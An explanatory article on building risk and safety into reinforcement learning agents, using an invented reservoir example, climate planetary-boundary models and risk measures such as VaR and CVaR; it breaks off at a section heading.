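# Encoding risk and safety in reinforcement learning agents, with environmental and climate examples

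## Sequential decisions, harm and uncertainty: the basic concepts

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to make a sequence of decisions. After each decision the agent receives a number called the reward, and over many attempts it shifts towards decisions that bring a high total reward. Its best-known successes are in games such as chess and Go, but running a reservoir or a fishery also requires a sequence of decisions. A manager acts, the water level or fish stock changes, partly because of that action and partly by chance, and the manager acts again. *Bridging adaptive management and reinforcement learning for more robust decisions* (Chapman, Xu and colleagues, 2023) compares reinforcement learning with adaptive management, the practice of managing an ecosystem while learning from the results.

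By default, the agent maximises its average return, which can be high even if disasters occasionally occur. Safe reinforcement learning is the subfield that addresses this problem. García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, define it as learning to maximise expected return where reasonable performance or respect for safety constraints also matters during learning or deployment. An encoding is a formal way to build a notion of risk or safety, such as "keep the chance of flooding below 1%", into an agent.

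### A reservoir as a Markov decision process

The standard mathematical description of a sequential decision problem is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards, and it rests on the assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and action. *Baseline hydropower generation offer curves* (2025) describes a hydropower reservoir in this form. The state comprises the water level, the week of the year and a variable on which the coming inflow depends. The action is the amount of water that the operator releases. Next week's level is this week's level plus the inflow minus the release:

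ℓ′ = ℓ + f − a

Because the inflow f is random, this sum gives the transition probabilities, meaning the probability of each next level given the current level and the release. The water itself is free, but the release determines how much electricity demand must be met by thermal plants, which cost money to run, and how much goes unmet, which is charged at a punitive price.

The Markov assumption holds only if the state includes any past information that helps predict what happens next. If a wet year makes another wet year more likely, a reservoir's water level is not enough, and the state must also include information about recent inflow. *Markov-Based Modelling for Reservoir Management* (2026) models a reservoir in the Spanish province of Jaén, both with independent inflows and with inflows that depend on earlier ones.

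*Gym4ReaL* (Salaorni, De Paola and colleagues, 2025) includes a reservoir problem based on records from Lake Como in northern Italy. Each day the agent observes the water level, a moving average of past demand and the time of year, then chooses how much water to release. The reward is a weighted sum of five penalties. Three concern water supply and apply to a shortfall against demand, a release beyond demand, and a level below a "starving" threshold. The fourth deducts 1 when the lake passes its overflow threshold, and the fifth penalizes choosing releases that the dam cannot physically make.

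A policy is a rule that gives the action, or the probabilities of actions, in each state. "Release the recent average of demand" is a policy, and Salaorni and colleagues used a rule of that sort as a baseline for their trained agent. The return is the total reward along one course of events, usually with later rewards discounted:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. A wet decade and a dry decade give different returns under the same policy, so the return is a random quantity. García and Fernández use the word for the expected total. Keeping it for the random total leaves a way to speak of the good and bad returns of a single policy.

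A cost is a signal of harm that the designer keeps separate from the reward. On Lake Como, by contrast, an overflow reduces the reward itself. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) describes a setup in which the environment returns one or more costs alongside the reward, such as a 1 whenever the system enters an unsafe state. *MARLIN* (2025), a study of learned control for reservoir networks, points out that flood safety conflicts with reliable supply, most of all in extreme events. Separate signals are useful here because a combined total for floods and shortages doesn't show which of them occurred.

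### Hold or draw down

Take an invented reservoir with one decision a year. The operator can hold, which keeps the reservoir high so that there is plenty of water to sell. In 95% of years holding earns 100. In the other 5% a flood arrives, the full reservoir cannot absorb it, and the operator loses 400. The alternative is to draw down: release water early, leave room for a flood, and earn 70 every year whatever the weather does. The means are

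hold: 0.95 × 100 + 0.05 × (−400) = 75

draw down: 70

An agent that maximises the mean therefore holds every year. If the years are independent, the chance of at least one flood loss within ten years is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Holding is still the correct choice for this objective because it earns more in the very long run. But the mean does not reflect whether the operator, or the town downstream, can absorb a loss of 400 along the way.

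García and Fernández reproduce an older example, from Heger (1994), in which the gap is wider. Two policies have expected returns of 311 + 2γ and 310 + 2γ, so the first is better by 1 on average. However, its worst-case return is 44 + 2γ, while the second policy's is still 310 + 2γ.

### How an agent learns a value function and a policy

Most learning methods rely on a value function, a table or neural network that gives expected returns. *Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2023) defines the two usual versions. V(s) is the expected return from state s if the agent follows its policy, and Q(s, a) is the expected return if it first takes action a in state s and then follows the policy. An agent with good Q-values can choose the action with the highest one without further calculation.

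It gets them by correcting guesses. Suppose that the estimate for "hold" stands at 75 and that the agent moves it a tenth of the way towards each year's result. A year without a flood lifts it to 77.5. A flood year drops it from 75 to 27.5, and it then takes nine flood-free years of holding before the estimate is back above 70. With smaller steps and many thousands of simulated years the estimate settles close to 75, and "hold" ranks first. Where decisions are linked, as they are on a real reservoir, the agent corrects towards the reward plus the discounted value of the state in which it has landed. In Q-learning, a standard method of this type, the rule is

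Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

where η is the step size, s′ is the next state and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there. Repeated many times, this carries the effect of a spring flood back to the autumn decision that filled the reservoir.

The agent ends up storing a single number, 75, for "hold". An action that earned exactly 75 every year would have the same value, so the agent could not tell the two apart from their values alone.

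*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, contrasts these value-based methods with policy optimisation, which adjusts the policy directly. In the invented reservoir example, the policy could be a single number, the probability x of holding. The mean is then 70 + 5x, so policy optimisation moves x towards 1. Both kinds of method are model-free. A model-based agent would learn the transition probabilities, here the 5%, and use them to compute the best action. All three methods lead to "hold" because they all maximise the mean.

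Chapman and colleagues explain that experience can come from a simulator, historical records or the real system. The choice matters a good deal when the harm is rare. The Lake Como records run from 1946 to 2010, and Salaorni and colleagues used 52 of those years for training and 13 for testing. A flood with a 5% chance each year would occur two or three times in 52 years, on average, and has about an even chance of not occurring in the 13 test years. A simulator can generate any number of floods, but they are only as realistic as the simulator. Learning on the real dam has a worse drawback, because an agent exploring at random has to visit an undesirable state before it can label it as undesirable, as García and Fernández observe.

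### Risk and safety

When designing an agent, it is useful to distinguish risk from safety, although García and Fernández treat them as opposites, as ordinary speech more or less does. Risk describes how likely and how severe bad outcomes are, while safety means staying within a limit. Holding carries a 5% risk of losing 400, but whether it is safe depends on the limit someone sets. For the same distribution of outcomes, holding is unsafe if the authorities tolerate a flood in at most 1% of years and safe if they tolerate one in up to 10%.

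*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another textbook, describes limits on expected, probabilistic or state-wise quantities. For a reservoir, these could be a cap on average flood damage per year, a cap on the chance of a flood, and a water level that never passes the crest of the dam. The same choice can meet one limit and break another. Holding loses 20 a year to floods on average (0.05 × 400), so a cap of 25 on expected losses would permit it, even though water would still pass the crest in one year out of twenty. Kushwaha and colleagues call a limit that applies at every step the stricter requirement, and a challenging one for a learning agent.

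Researchers have not agreed on what risk means. *Modeling Risk in Reinforcement Learning* (Villalobos-Arias, Martin and colleagues, 2023) searched six digital libraries for work published between January 2017 and August 2022, narrowed 418 papers down to 72, and found no general definition of risk or its types. Some papers tie risk to the randomness of the environment, some to error states, and others to costs or constraints. The review proposes its own definition, in which a "risk factor" is a group of transitions that are bad for one of two reasons: the same action in the same state could have turned out better, or the outcome is undesirable and the agent has not yet explored the action enough to know. The flood after "hold" is bad for the first reason, since holding usually earns 100.

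They counted 178 risk factors in the 72 papers. In 112 cases, the bad outcome was certain once the agent took the relevant action. Only four had a probability between 1% and 10%, the range that includes the invented flood, and none had a probability below 1%, although they could not assign a frequency to 35 of the risk factors. The harm fell on the agent itself in 148 cases and on objects, resources or the surrounding environment in 20. These counts rest on their own judgement, and they included only papers from AI-related venues, so work in hydrology or fisheries journals is missing. Even so, papers that deal mostly with certain harm to the agent itself offer limited guidance on rare floods that threaten a town.

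### Chance and ignorance

An outcome can be uncertain because of ignorance (epistemic uncertainty) or chance (aleatoric uncertainty). *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) illustrates the difference with a die. Not knowing how many sides the die has is epistemic uncertainty, and looking at the die removes it. Which number a fair six-sided die will show is a matter of aleatoric uncertainty, which remains even after inspecting the die. García and Fernández make the same distinction for an MDP, between "inherent uncertainty", which comes from the random nature of the system, and "parameter uncertainty", which arises when nobody knows the transition probabilities exactly.

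The hypothetical reservoir involves both kinds of uncertainty, because the 5% flood probability is itself an estimate. If floods occur with probability p, holding earns 100 − 500p on average, which equals 70 when p is 6%. Above 6%, drawing down is better even for an agent that maximizes only the average return. If the 5% came from two floods in 40 years of records, one more flood in those years would have raised the estimate to 7.5% and reversed the decision. Another 200 years of records would make the estimate much more precise if the climate stayed the same, but they would not change the river's chance of flooding.

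In practice, incomplete knowledge and random variation can be hard to tell apart. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) cites recent doubts about whether they can be cleanly separated in large learned models, because they interact there. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues assume that every risk begins with ignorance, since the agent starts with no knowledge. They found that ignorance was the only source of uncertainty in 90 of the 178 risk factors, so an agent could avoid these once it had learned enough. In the other 88, chance remained after learning.

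Uncertainty is called deep when experts cannot agree on the probabilities of the possible futures. Chapman and colleagues criticise the usual methods of adaptive management for assuming that managers can quantify their uncertainties precisely. Their example is duck hunting in the United States, where the Fish and Wildlife Service has used monitoring data to revise its population models since 1995. Those models leave out climate change, and changes in the system are beginning to limit their use, a problem that more historical data would not fix.

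### Five places for an encoding

A designer who wants the agent to draw down, or at least to hold less readily, can intervene at five points.

| Where the encoding sits | What the designer changes | On the invented reservoir |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | The numbers that the agent adds up | Charge a flood at more than 400 |
| Risk measure | The summary of the return that the agent maximises | Compare the worst years instead of the mean |
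| Constraint | The set of policies that the agent may choose from | Maximise the mean, with floods in at most 1% of years |
| Action filter | The actions that reach the dam | Block "hold" when the forecast warns of a flood |
| Model | The transition probabilities | Judge "hold" as if floods came in 8% of years |

García and Fernández sorted the field differently, by what the agent optimises and how it explores. One branch of their classification changes the optimisation criterion and has four groups. The constrained criterion maximises the expected return subject to limits, as in a constrained MDP, and matches the third row of the table. The worst-case criterion picks the policy whose worst return is highest. Where "worst" ranges over possible transition probabilities, this is an encoding in the model; where it ranges over courses of events, it behaves like an extreme risk measure. Risk-sensitive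 criteria trade expected return against risk by means of an adjustable parameter, for example by maximising

E(G) − βω

where ω may be the variance of the return or the probability of ending in an error state, and a larger β means more caution. A penalty in the reward often amounts to the same thing. The remaining group, "other", collects measures from finance. The boundaries are loose: García and Fernández discuss an algorithm based on conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average of the worst fraction of outcomes, under "other", whereas Kushwaha and colleagues, restating the classification in 2026, list CVaR as risk-sensitive.

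Action filters, also known as shields, do not clearly fit any of the four criteria because they leave the objective unchanged. They are closest to the other branch, which changes how the agent explores by using either outside knowledge, such as a teacher's advice, or a measure of risk. However, a filter that stays in place after training affects more than exploration.

Kushwaha and colleagues describe the constrained approach as the prevalent one in recent years. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues also found it the most common in their sample, where 18 of the 72 papers used it. They found no papers that used a worst-case criterion, but suggested it might suit problems in which human lives are at stake.

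## Putting harm into the reward, and what a reward cannot express

The simplest encoding subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever harm occurs. Let c be a cost signal that equals 1 in a year with a flood and 0 in any other year. The agent then maximises the average of

r − wc

where the weight w is the price that the designer puts on a flood, on top of any loss that the reward r already includes. Nothing else about the agent has to change, so any standard learning method will do. Salaorni and colleagues took this route on Lake Como when they deducted 1 for an overflow.

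In the invented reservoir example, with its 5% chance of a flood, the score for holding becomes 75 − 0.05w and the score for drawing down stays at 70, so the two are equal at w = 100.

| Weight w | Score for holding | Score for drawing down | Best choice | Yearly chance of a flood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75 | 70 | Hold | 5% |
| 50 | 72.5 | 70 | Hold | 5% |
| 100 | 70 | 70 | Either | Anything from 0 to 5% |
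| 150 | 67.5 | 70 | Draw down | 0 |

Suppose the authorities tolerate a flood in 1% of years. The operator could meet that limit exactly by holding with probability 0.2 each year, but no weight makes the agent prefer this plan to all others. If the agent holds with probability x, its score is 70 + (5 − 0.05w)x. The score rises with x when w is below 100, so the agent always holds, and falls with x when w is above 100, so it never holds. At exactly 100, every x gives the same score, so the agent has no reason to prefer the 1% plan to always holding, which carries a 5% risk. A real reservoir offers many more policies, so the risk would fall in smaller steps as the weight rises, but it would still fall in steps.

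The agent weighs the penalty against revenue, so the penalty's effect also depends on prices. At w = 150 the agent draws down. If electricity then becomes a fifth more expensive, a flood-free year of holding earns 120 and drawing down earns 84. Holding now scores 0.95 × 120 − 20 − 7.5 = 86.5, so the agent goes back to holding, even though the river is no less dangerous than before. A designer who wants to keep the flood risk below a limit has to retune the weight after each such change.

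### One reward for several aims

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, asked which tasks a designer can express as an ordinary reward, meaning a single number that depends only on the current state and action. They define a task as a ranking of all policies from worst to best. A reward expresses the task if ranking the policies by expected return gives the same order.

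Their first theorem concerns several rewards R₁, …, Rₖ, such as one for flood safety and one for electricity sales. Write Jᵢ for the expected discounted total of Rᵢ under a given policy, and suppose that some rule ranks policies by these totals. If any single reward reproduces the ranking, then a weighted sum does:

R = w₁R₁ + … + wₖRₖ

So no single reward can express a rule that no weighted sum can reproduce. "Maximise A subject to B" is one such rule. In Skalse and Abate's definition, a policy that meets the limit on B beats any policy that does not. Among policies that meet it, the one with more A is better, and among those that break it, the one closer to the limit is better. In the invented reservoir with a 1% flood limit, holding in 10% of years beats never holding, because it earns more within the limit, and beats holding in 50% of years, because that breaks the limit. A weighted sum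 is linear in the share of years spent holding, so it can't rank 10% above both 0% and 50%.

The only exceptions are cases where the constraint has no real effect: every policy meets it, no policy gets past the threshold, or A and B rank policies identically.

The theorem holds because expected returns are linear. One can compute a policy's expected return by counting how often it takes each action in each state, discounting later uses, multiplying each count by the reward for that state and action, and adding the results. Every Jᵢ is therefore a linear function of the same discounted counts. The expected return from a single reward is also linear in those counts, so if it depends on the policy only through J₁, …, Jₖ, it must be a weighted sum of them. Skalse and Abate compare the result to the economist John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem that, under certain conditions, a group's utility must be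 a weighted sum of its members' utilities.

Several other plausible instructions for a reservoir fail the same test. One is strict priority, where flood safety comes first and electricity sales only break ties. Another is to make the worst-served aim as well served as possible, and a third is to meet as many targets as possible. Each has trivial exceptions. For example, the second passes the test when the same aim is always the worst served.

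### Caution about the total

An operator may also care about a single quantity, money, but be cautious about it. Economists model this with a concave utility function U, which flattens as the total rises, so that losing 400 hurts more than gaining 400 helps. A designer might hope to replace the original reward with a new one whose return is U(G). Skalse and Abate's second theorem rules this out. If the discount factor γ is at least 0.5 and two rewards rank all courses of events in the same order, their returns must satisfy

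G₁ = bG₂ + a, with b > 0

The designer can scale the return or add a constant to it, but cannot transform it nonlinearly. This rules out the standard risk-averse utilities: exponential (−e^(−αG)), power (G^(1−α), suitably scaled), logarithmic (ln G) and quadratic (G − αG²).

The quadratic case shows what goes wrong. Over two years the return is G = r₀ + γr₁, and its square is

G² = r₀² + 2γr₀r₁ + γ²r₁²

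The middle term multiplies the two years' results together. A reward that depends only on the current state and action cannot include this term, because the harm done by this year's loss depends on last year's loss.

A penalty can still make an agent cautious about each year separately. At w = 150, the agent draws down even though holding earns more money on average. But it treats the third flood in a decade the same as the first, while an operator whose savings cover only two floods would treat the third differently.

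The condition on γ comes from the proof, in which Skalse and Abate build courses of events out of two repeated steps and need to mix them in every possible proportion. They can do this when γ is at least 0.5, because sums of selected terms from 1, γ, γ², … can then reach any value between 0 and 1/(1 − γ). They don't know whether the theorem fails below 0.5, but designers nearly always choose a higher value, typically at least 0.9.

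A more important qualification is that the theorem covers all sequences of states and actions, including those the environment makes impossible. Restricting it to possible sequences can change the conclusion. If the environment is shaped like a tree, so that only one history leads to each state, and all rewards stop at the end of each branch, a designer can write a reward that transforms the return in any way. Skalse and Abate give little weight to this exception because such a reward requires detailed knowledge of the environment and would induce different behaviour elsewhere. An operator with a good simulator might not mind needing that knowledge. The size of the tree is a bigger obstacle, because with ten possible inflows a week, a single year has 10⁵² inflow histories.

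### Staying able to return

Some safety instructions concern what the agent could do, whether or not it ever does it. For example, an agent told to "always be able to return to the start state" must keep a route back open but doesn't have to take it. Skalse and Abate call such tasks modal, the philosophical term for facts about what is possible or necessary. They write the reward as R(s, a, τ), so that it can depend on the transition probabilities τ, which determine which states the agent can still reach.

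Their third theorem shows that an ordinary reward can express a modal task in any one environment, because the designer can insert the known τ and write down the resulting numbers. It also shows that no single reward expresses the task in every environment, unless the dependence on τ doesn't affect the ranking of policies.

In an invented fishery, the stock can recover from any level above 200 tonnes while the sea is cool, but only from levels above 400 tonnes once the sea has warmed. A reward that deducts 1 whenever the stock falls below 200 tonnes discourages irreversible loss in the cool sea. In the warm sea, an agent could fish the stock down to 300 tonnes without penalty, and the stock would never recover. The states from which a policy can still avoid harm form a safe set, and the designer cannot find its boundary without knowing how the stock grows.

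Skalse and Abate argue that a separate reward for each environment is not good enough, because someone would have to list all the states from which return is possible. This objection is practical, and the list might be feasible for a single well-understood dam. The objection is more convincing when the environment is changing or a simulator differs from the real system. If the simulator underestimates the danger, an agent that avoids states close to danger has some margin, unlike one that avoids only the dangerous states.

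Skalse and Abate also sketch a way to learn such tasks. The agent learns an additional value function V₁, which measures how well it could return to the start if it tried, and multiplies its main reward by tanh(V₁(s′)), where s′ is the next state. This factor is zero when return is impossible. Since the agent learns V₁ from experience, the reward adapts to the environment. They did not implement or test the method.

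### When one good policy is enough

The limits look less severe if the designer only needs the reward to make the desired policy optimal. Skalse and Abate point out that this is possible for any deterministic, stationary policy, meaning one that always takes the same action in the same state. The reward is 0 for the policy's action and −1 for any other. A rule such as "draw down whenever the lake is above a certain level in October" can therefore be optimal under some reward.

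However, the recipe assumes that the designer already knows the right policy, which leaves the agent little to learn. It also treats all mistakes alike. An agent that departs from the rule once in a dry week loses as much reward as one that does so once just before a flood. This matters because agents in complex environments seldom find the best policy, which is why Skalse and Abate require the whole ranking of policies to be right.

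Even the weaker requirement rules out policies that must be random. If two actions are both optimal in a state, any mixture of them is optimal too, so no reward can make "play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability" the only optimal policy. The same is true of the plan to hold in one year out of five.

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, studied a requirement between these two, in which the designer divides deterministic policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones. In one of their examples, adapted here to a reservoir with two seasons, drawing down in spring, in autumn or in both is acceptable, but holding in both is not. If all three acceptable policies must be equally good, then holding has to be worth as much as drawing down in each season, so holding in both becomes optimal too. This failure comes from requiring equal value, which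 the task doesn't need. If acceptable policies may differ in value, a small penalty for holding in either season ranks the unacceptable policy last.

Abel and colleagues also considered rankings of policies and of courses of events, and found tasks of each type that no ordinary reward can express. More usefully for a designer, they gave polynomial-time algorithms that determine whether a suitable reward exists for a given task and, if so, return it. But the algorithms require the environment as an input, and it must have finitely many states.

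### Adding a memory of past losses

When the reward depends on the past, the designer can add that history to the state, which is called state augmentation. Suppose the invented reservoir runs for two years, and the operator's savings cover one flood but a second would cost an extra 3,000. The ordinary state doesn't record floods, so a reward based on it cannot charge the extra amount only for the second one. Without that record, the agent's best plan is to hold in one year and draw down in the other, for an expected total of 145. Holding in both years has a lower expected total of 150 − 0.05² × 3,000 = 142.5.

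Now add a variable n, the number of floods so far. The reward can deduct the extra 3,000 when a flood occurs and n is already 1. Working backwards from the second year:

- If n = 1, holding is worth 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 3,400 = −75, so the agent draws down and earns 70.
- If n = 0, a first flood is still affordable, so the agent holds and earns 75 on average.
- In the first year, holding is worth 75 + 0.95 × 75 + 0.05 × 70 = 149.75, while drawing down is worth 70 + 75 = 145.

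The best policy is to hold until a flood occurs and then draw down. It earns 149.75 on average, more than the 142.5 from holding in both years, and it never risks a second flood. The reward is an ordinary one on the larger state, so an ordinary learning method can maximise it. This is consistent with Skalse and Abate's theorems, which apply to a fixed set of states.

For a utility of the total return, the memory is the running total y, which becomes y + r after each reward. The agent receives nothing until the end and then receives U(y), so its expected return is exactly the expected utility. With discounting, the memory follows a slightly different rule, which *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (2026) gives as

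z′ = (z + r)/γ

Dividing by γ at each step expresses past results in the units of the current year. Exponential utility needs no memory of past losses when there is no discounting, because those losses multiply the utility of every option by the same factor and leave their order unchanged. *Risk-averse autonomous systems* (2021) explains that the current state alone is not generally enough for other expected utilities or for CVaR. The review traces the idea of a larger state back to at least 1977.

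*Regret Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that the current state and the total reward so far are sufficient information for optimizing a broad class of risk objectives, namely weighted averages over the quantiles of the return. Other methods track a different quantity alongside the state. *Saute RL* (2022) uses the remaining safety budget, which would be the amount of flood damage the operator can still accept. *On Optimizing the Conditional Value-at-Risk of a Maximum Cost* (2021) uses the worst cost so far, which suits a flood if the peak water level matters more than the sum of all levels.

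Augmentation makes the learning problem harder. The agent has to learn what to do for each combination of water level and past losses, and exact planning becomes more complicated because the running total of losses is continuous. A reward that arrives only at the end also gives the agent little guidance before then. According to *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity*, designers often resort to capping rewards or to specially designed training schedules. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) describes an alternative that spreads the reward signal over time.

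Giving an agent a memory of the past does not solve every problem in Skalse and Abate's list. Counting past floods doesn't show an agent whether a fish stock can still recover. It also doesn't turn a 1% limit on the chance of flooding into a reward penalty, because that limit applies to everything the policy might cause, including in years that turn out dry.

### Rewards for staying within planetary boundaries

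Climate policy offers a test of how much the choice of reward matters. Planetary boundaries are proposed limits on human pressure on the Earth, such as a cap on carbon in the atmosphere. Researchers often combine them with social foundations, or minimum levels of human welfare. In *Deep reinforcement learning in World-Earth system models to discover sustainable management strategies* (2019), Strnad, Barfuss and colleagues trained agents to stay within the boundaries and above the foundations, using highly simplified models of society and climate.

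The smaller model, AYS, tracks excess carbon in the atmosphere, yearly economic output and the stock of knowledge about renewable energy. The carbon boundary is 345 gigatonnes and the social foundation is an output of $40 trillion a year. Each year a single decision-maker, representing the whole world, can make renewables cheaper relative to fossil fuels, halve the basic rate of economic growth, do both or do neither. Without intervention, the model moves from its present-day starting point towards a stagnant fossil economy with 350 gigatonnes of excess carbon, just beyond the boundary. In the desirable "green" future, excess carbon disappears while output and renewable knowledge keep growing.

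Strnad and colleagues compared two rewards. The survival reward is 1 in every step within the boundaries and 0 otherwise. The boundary-distance reward grows with the distance from the boundaries, relative to today's distance. After enough training, agents with the distance reward always headed for the green future. Some agents with the survival reward did too, but others ended up close to the boundaries with no renewable knowledge, where they had to keep intervening forever to avoid crossing them.

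From that region, which the researchers call the backwaters, the green future is out of reach. The survival reward gives an agent no reason to avoid the backwaters. The agent receives 1 a year whether it enters them or heads for the green future, and with the discount factor of 0.96 used in training, either path has a total discounted reward of 25 if it lasts forever. The agent followed its reward, but that reward encoded only "stay within the boundaries" and left out "stay able to reach a state where management can stop", which is a modal task. The distance reward avoided the backwaters in this model because they lie near the boundaries. In a model with a dead end far from any boundary, the same reward could lead the agent into it.

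Success depended on timing in both cases. Successful agents began by supporting renewables and slowing growth together, then relied mainly on supporting renewables so that output would not fall below the social foundation. If renewable knowledge was too low when they made this switch, the path led to the backwaters. The agents also found acceptable paths that an earlier calculation on a grid of states had ruled out. In a second model, with seven variables, some partly trained agents did nothing between years 20 and 60 and crossed the carbon boundary more than a century after the start. With further training they learned to act earlier, but they later became less successful, possibly because their stored experience contained too few examples of the early years.

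These results concern limits more than risk because both models are deterministic. A given course of action either crosses a boundary or does not, and there are no rare disasters to avoid. When the researchers added noise to the agents' observations, performance could fall sharply, especially in the larger model.

Wolf, Shawe-Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *Can Reinforcement Learning support policy makers?*, returned to the AYS model with three rewards:

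- the squared distance from the boundaries;
- the same distance reward, halved in years with one intervention and quartered in years with both;
- a sparse reward of 1 for reaching the green future, −1 for crossing a boundary and 0 otherwise.

The distance reward led agents to the green future most consistently. Penalizing interventions made them choose "do nothing" more often, but mainly later in a run. In the runs that Wolf and colleagues examined, the mix of the first 50 actions was the same under all three rewards. Agents used both interventions in about three quarters of those years and supported renewables alone in the rest, apparently because the benefit of acting early outweighed the penalty. Results also depended on the learning algorithm. PPO did best with the distance reward but worse than the other methods with the other rewards. Each setting had only three training runs, so small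 differences between methods mean little.

They also set the carbon boundary at 600 gigatonnes instead of 345. This changes the reward, because the stagnant fossil economy, at 350 gigatonnes, is then within the limits and reaching it no longer counts as a violation.

Those experiments used a single decision-maker for the whole world. *Crafting desirable climate trajectories with RL explored socio-environmental simulations* (Rudd-Jones, Thendean and Pérez-Ortiz, 2024) gave the AYS model several agents that share an atmosphere but have their own economies. Agents with a shared goal reached the green future in over 90% of test episodes, while agents with opposing rewards rarely did. *Generalizing human-Earth systems modeling and decision-making* (Yuan and Li, 2026) proposed a multi-agent framework for problems that include planetary boundaries.

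Vrizzi and O'Neill (2025), in *Modelling the Doughnut of social and planetary boundaries with frugal machine learning*, combined an environmental and a social indicator into one score. The "Doughnut", a framework by the economist Kate Raworth, is the space between the social minimum and the planetary limits. If both indicators are above their thresholds, the score is their weighted sum. If either falls short, only the shortfalls count, so a social surplus cannot offset an environmental shortfall. With equal weights, an environmental result of −0.1 and a social result of 0.9 give −0.05, whereas a plain weighted sum would give 0.4.

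Their agent moved through a grid of 100 combinations of consumption and resource efficiency, and its reward was the score of each combination it reached. It learned to reach the Doughnut and to avoid barriers the researchers added. The model is a toy with a known answer, and about 91% of randomly chosen combinations lie outside the Doughnut. The discount factor strongly affected the route because the agent started far from the Doughnut, where nearby scores did not show which way to go.

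Within the Doughnut, the two indicators can compensate for each other, so margins of 0.1 and 0.3 score the same as 0.2 and 0.2. Vrizzi and O'Neill acknowledge that this is not strictly consistent with strong sustainability, the principle that good performance on one indicator should not offset poor performance on another. The distance reward used by Wolf and colleagues allows more compensation because it adds up squared distances for carbon, output and renewable knowledge. An agent can gain reward from higher output while its carbon margin shrinks, until it reaches the boundary.

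## Measuring and avoiding the worst outcomes

Skalse and Abate's theorems show that rewriting the reward seldom makes an agent cautious about its total return. A designer can instead leave the reward unchanged and have the agent maximise a risk measure rather than the average return. A risk measure is a function that turns a whole distribution of outcomes into one number.

### From variance to CVaR

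Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. In the invented reservoir, holding earns 100 in 95% of years and loses 400 in the rest, so its variance is 11,875, while drawing down always earns 70 and has a variance of 0. An agent that maximises the mean minus k times the variance draws down once k exceeds about 0.0004. However, unusually good years raise the variance just as unusually bad ones do. A third option that earns 70 in 95% of years and 570 in the rest never earns less than drawing down and has a mean of 95, but its variance is also 11,875. At k = 0.003 it scores 95 − 35.6 = 59.4, so the agent draws down instead, which scores 70.

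Exponential utility gives losses more weight than gains. Its results are easiest to read as a certainty equivalent, the sure amount that the agent values as highly as the gamble:

−(1/θ) ln E[e^(−θG)]

where G is the return and a larger θ means more caution. The agent switches from holding to drawing down when θ passes about 0.00075. At θ = 0.01, it values holding no more than a certain loss of 112. A designer may find it hard to choose θ, because a rule such as "plan for the worst year in twenty" does not translate into a value of θ.

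Value at risk (VaR) is closer to how regulators write rules. It is the threshold that separates the worst fraction α of outcomes from the rest. For holding, VaR at α = 10% is 100, because floods make up only half of the worst tenth of years. It would still be 100 if a flood caused a loss of 4,000 instead of 400, so an agent that maximised this VaR would hold in either case.

At exactly α = 5%, any number from −400 to 100 separates the flood years from the others. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) uses the upper end of this range, 100. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (Godbout and Durand, 2025) uses the lower end, −400. An operator who sets α equal to the estimated chance of a flood could therefore get opposite advice from two correct programs.

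Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average of the worst fraction α of outcomes. It equals the mean at α = 100% and the worst possible outcome at α = 0. At α = 5%, the worst outcomes of holding are all floods, so its CVaR is −400. At α = 10%, half are floods and half are ordinary years, so its CVaR is (−400 + 100)/2 = −150. The CVaR of drawing down is 70 at every α. The CVaR of holding stays below 70 until α reaches about 83%, so an agent that maximizes CVaR has to be nearly indifferent to risk before it chooses to hold.

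A common shortcut defines CVaR as the average of all outcomes no better than VaR. *Safety-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Control via Risk-Sensitive Action-Value Iteration and Quantile Regression* (Enwerem, Puranic and colleagues, 2025) uses a version for costs, where high outcomes are bad and a confidence level β replaces 1 − α. The shortcut is correct for continuous distributions, but it fails for holding at α = 10%. Every outcome of holding is no better than the VaR of 100, so the shortcut averages them all and gives 75, the ordinary mean.

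| Measure | Hold | Draw down |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 75 | 70 |
| Variance | 11,875 | 0 |
| Certainty equivalent, θ = 0.01 | −112 | 70 |
| VaR, α = 10% | 100 | 70 |
| CVaR, α = 10% | −150 | 70 |
| CVaR, α = 5% | −400 | 70 |

### Coherent risk measures

Mathematicians call a risk measure coherent if it satisfies a short list of axioms. For returns, where higher is better, the usual four are:

- Monotonicity: an option that does at least as well in every circumstance gets at least as high a value.
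- Translation invariance: adding a sure 10 to every outcome adds 10 to the value.
- Positive homogeneity: doubling every outcome doubles the value.
- Superadditivity: the value of two options together is at least the sum of their separate values. For costs the inequality is reversed, and the axiom is called subadditivity.

The last axiom means that pooling risks should not make them worse, and VaR violates it. Suppose an authority runs two of the invented reservoirs on independent rivers, holds at both and sets α = 8%. Each reservoir floods in only 5% of years, so each has a VaR of 100, for a total of 200. But at least one reservoir floods in 9.75% of years, which is more than 8%, so the VaR of the combined return is −300. An authority that added the separate figures would miss this risk. CVaR satisfies the axiom in this example. It is −212.5 for each reservoir, or −425 in total, and about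 −316 for the two together.

Penalising variance breaks monotonicity, as the option with the occasional 570 showed. Exponential utility breaks positive homogeneity. At θ = 0.001, doubling every outcome of holding raises its certainty equivalent from about 68 to only about 118, rather than 136. This failure is arguably a strength, since a town that can absorb a loss of 400 may not survive a loss of 800.

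CVaR satisfies all four axioms, and Hau and colleagues note that it has become a standard in banking regulations. They also study a more cautious coherent measure, entropic value at risk (EVaR), which is based on exponential utility. For holding at α = 10%, EVaR is about −343, compared with −150 for CVaR.

### CVaR as a shortfall and as pessimism

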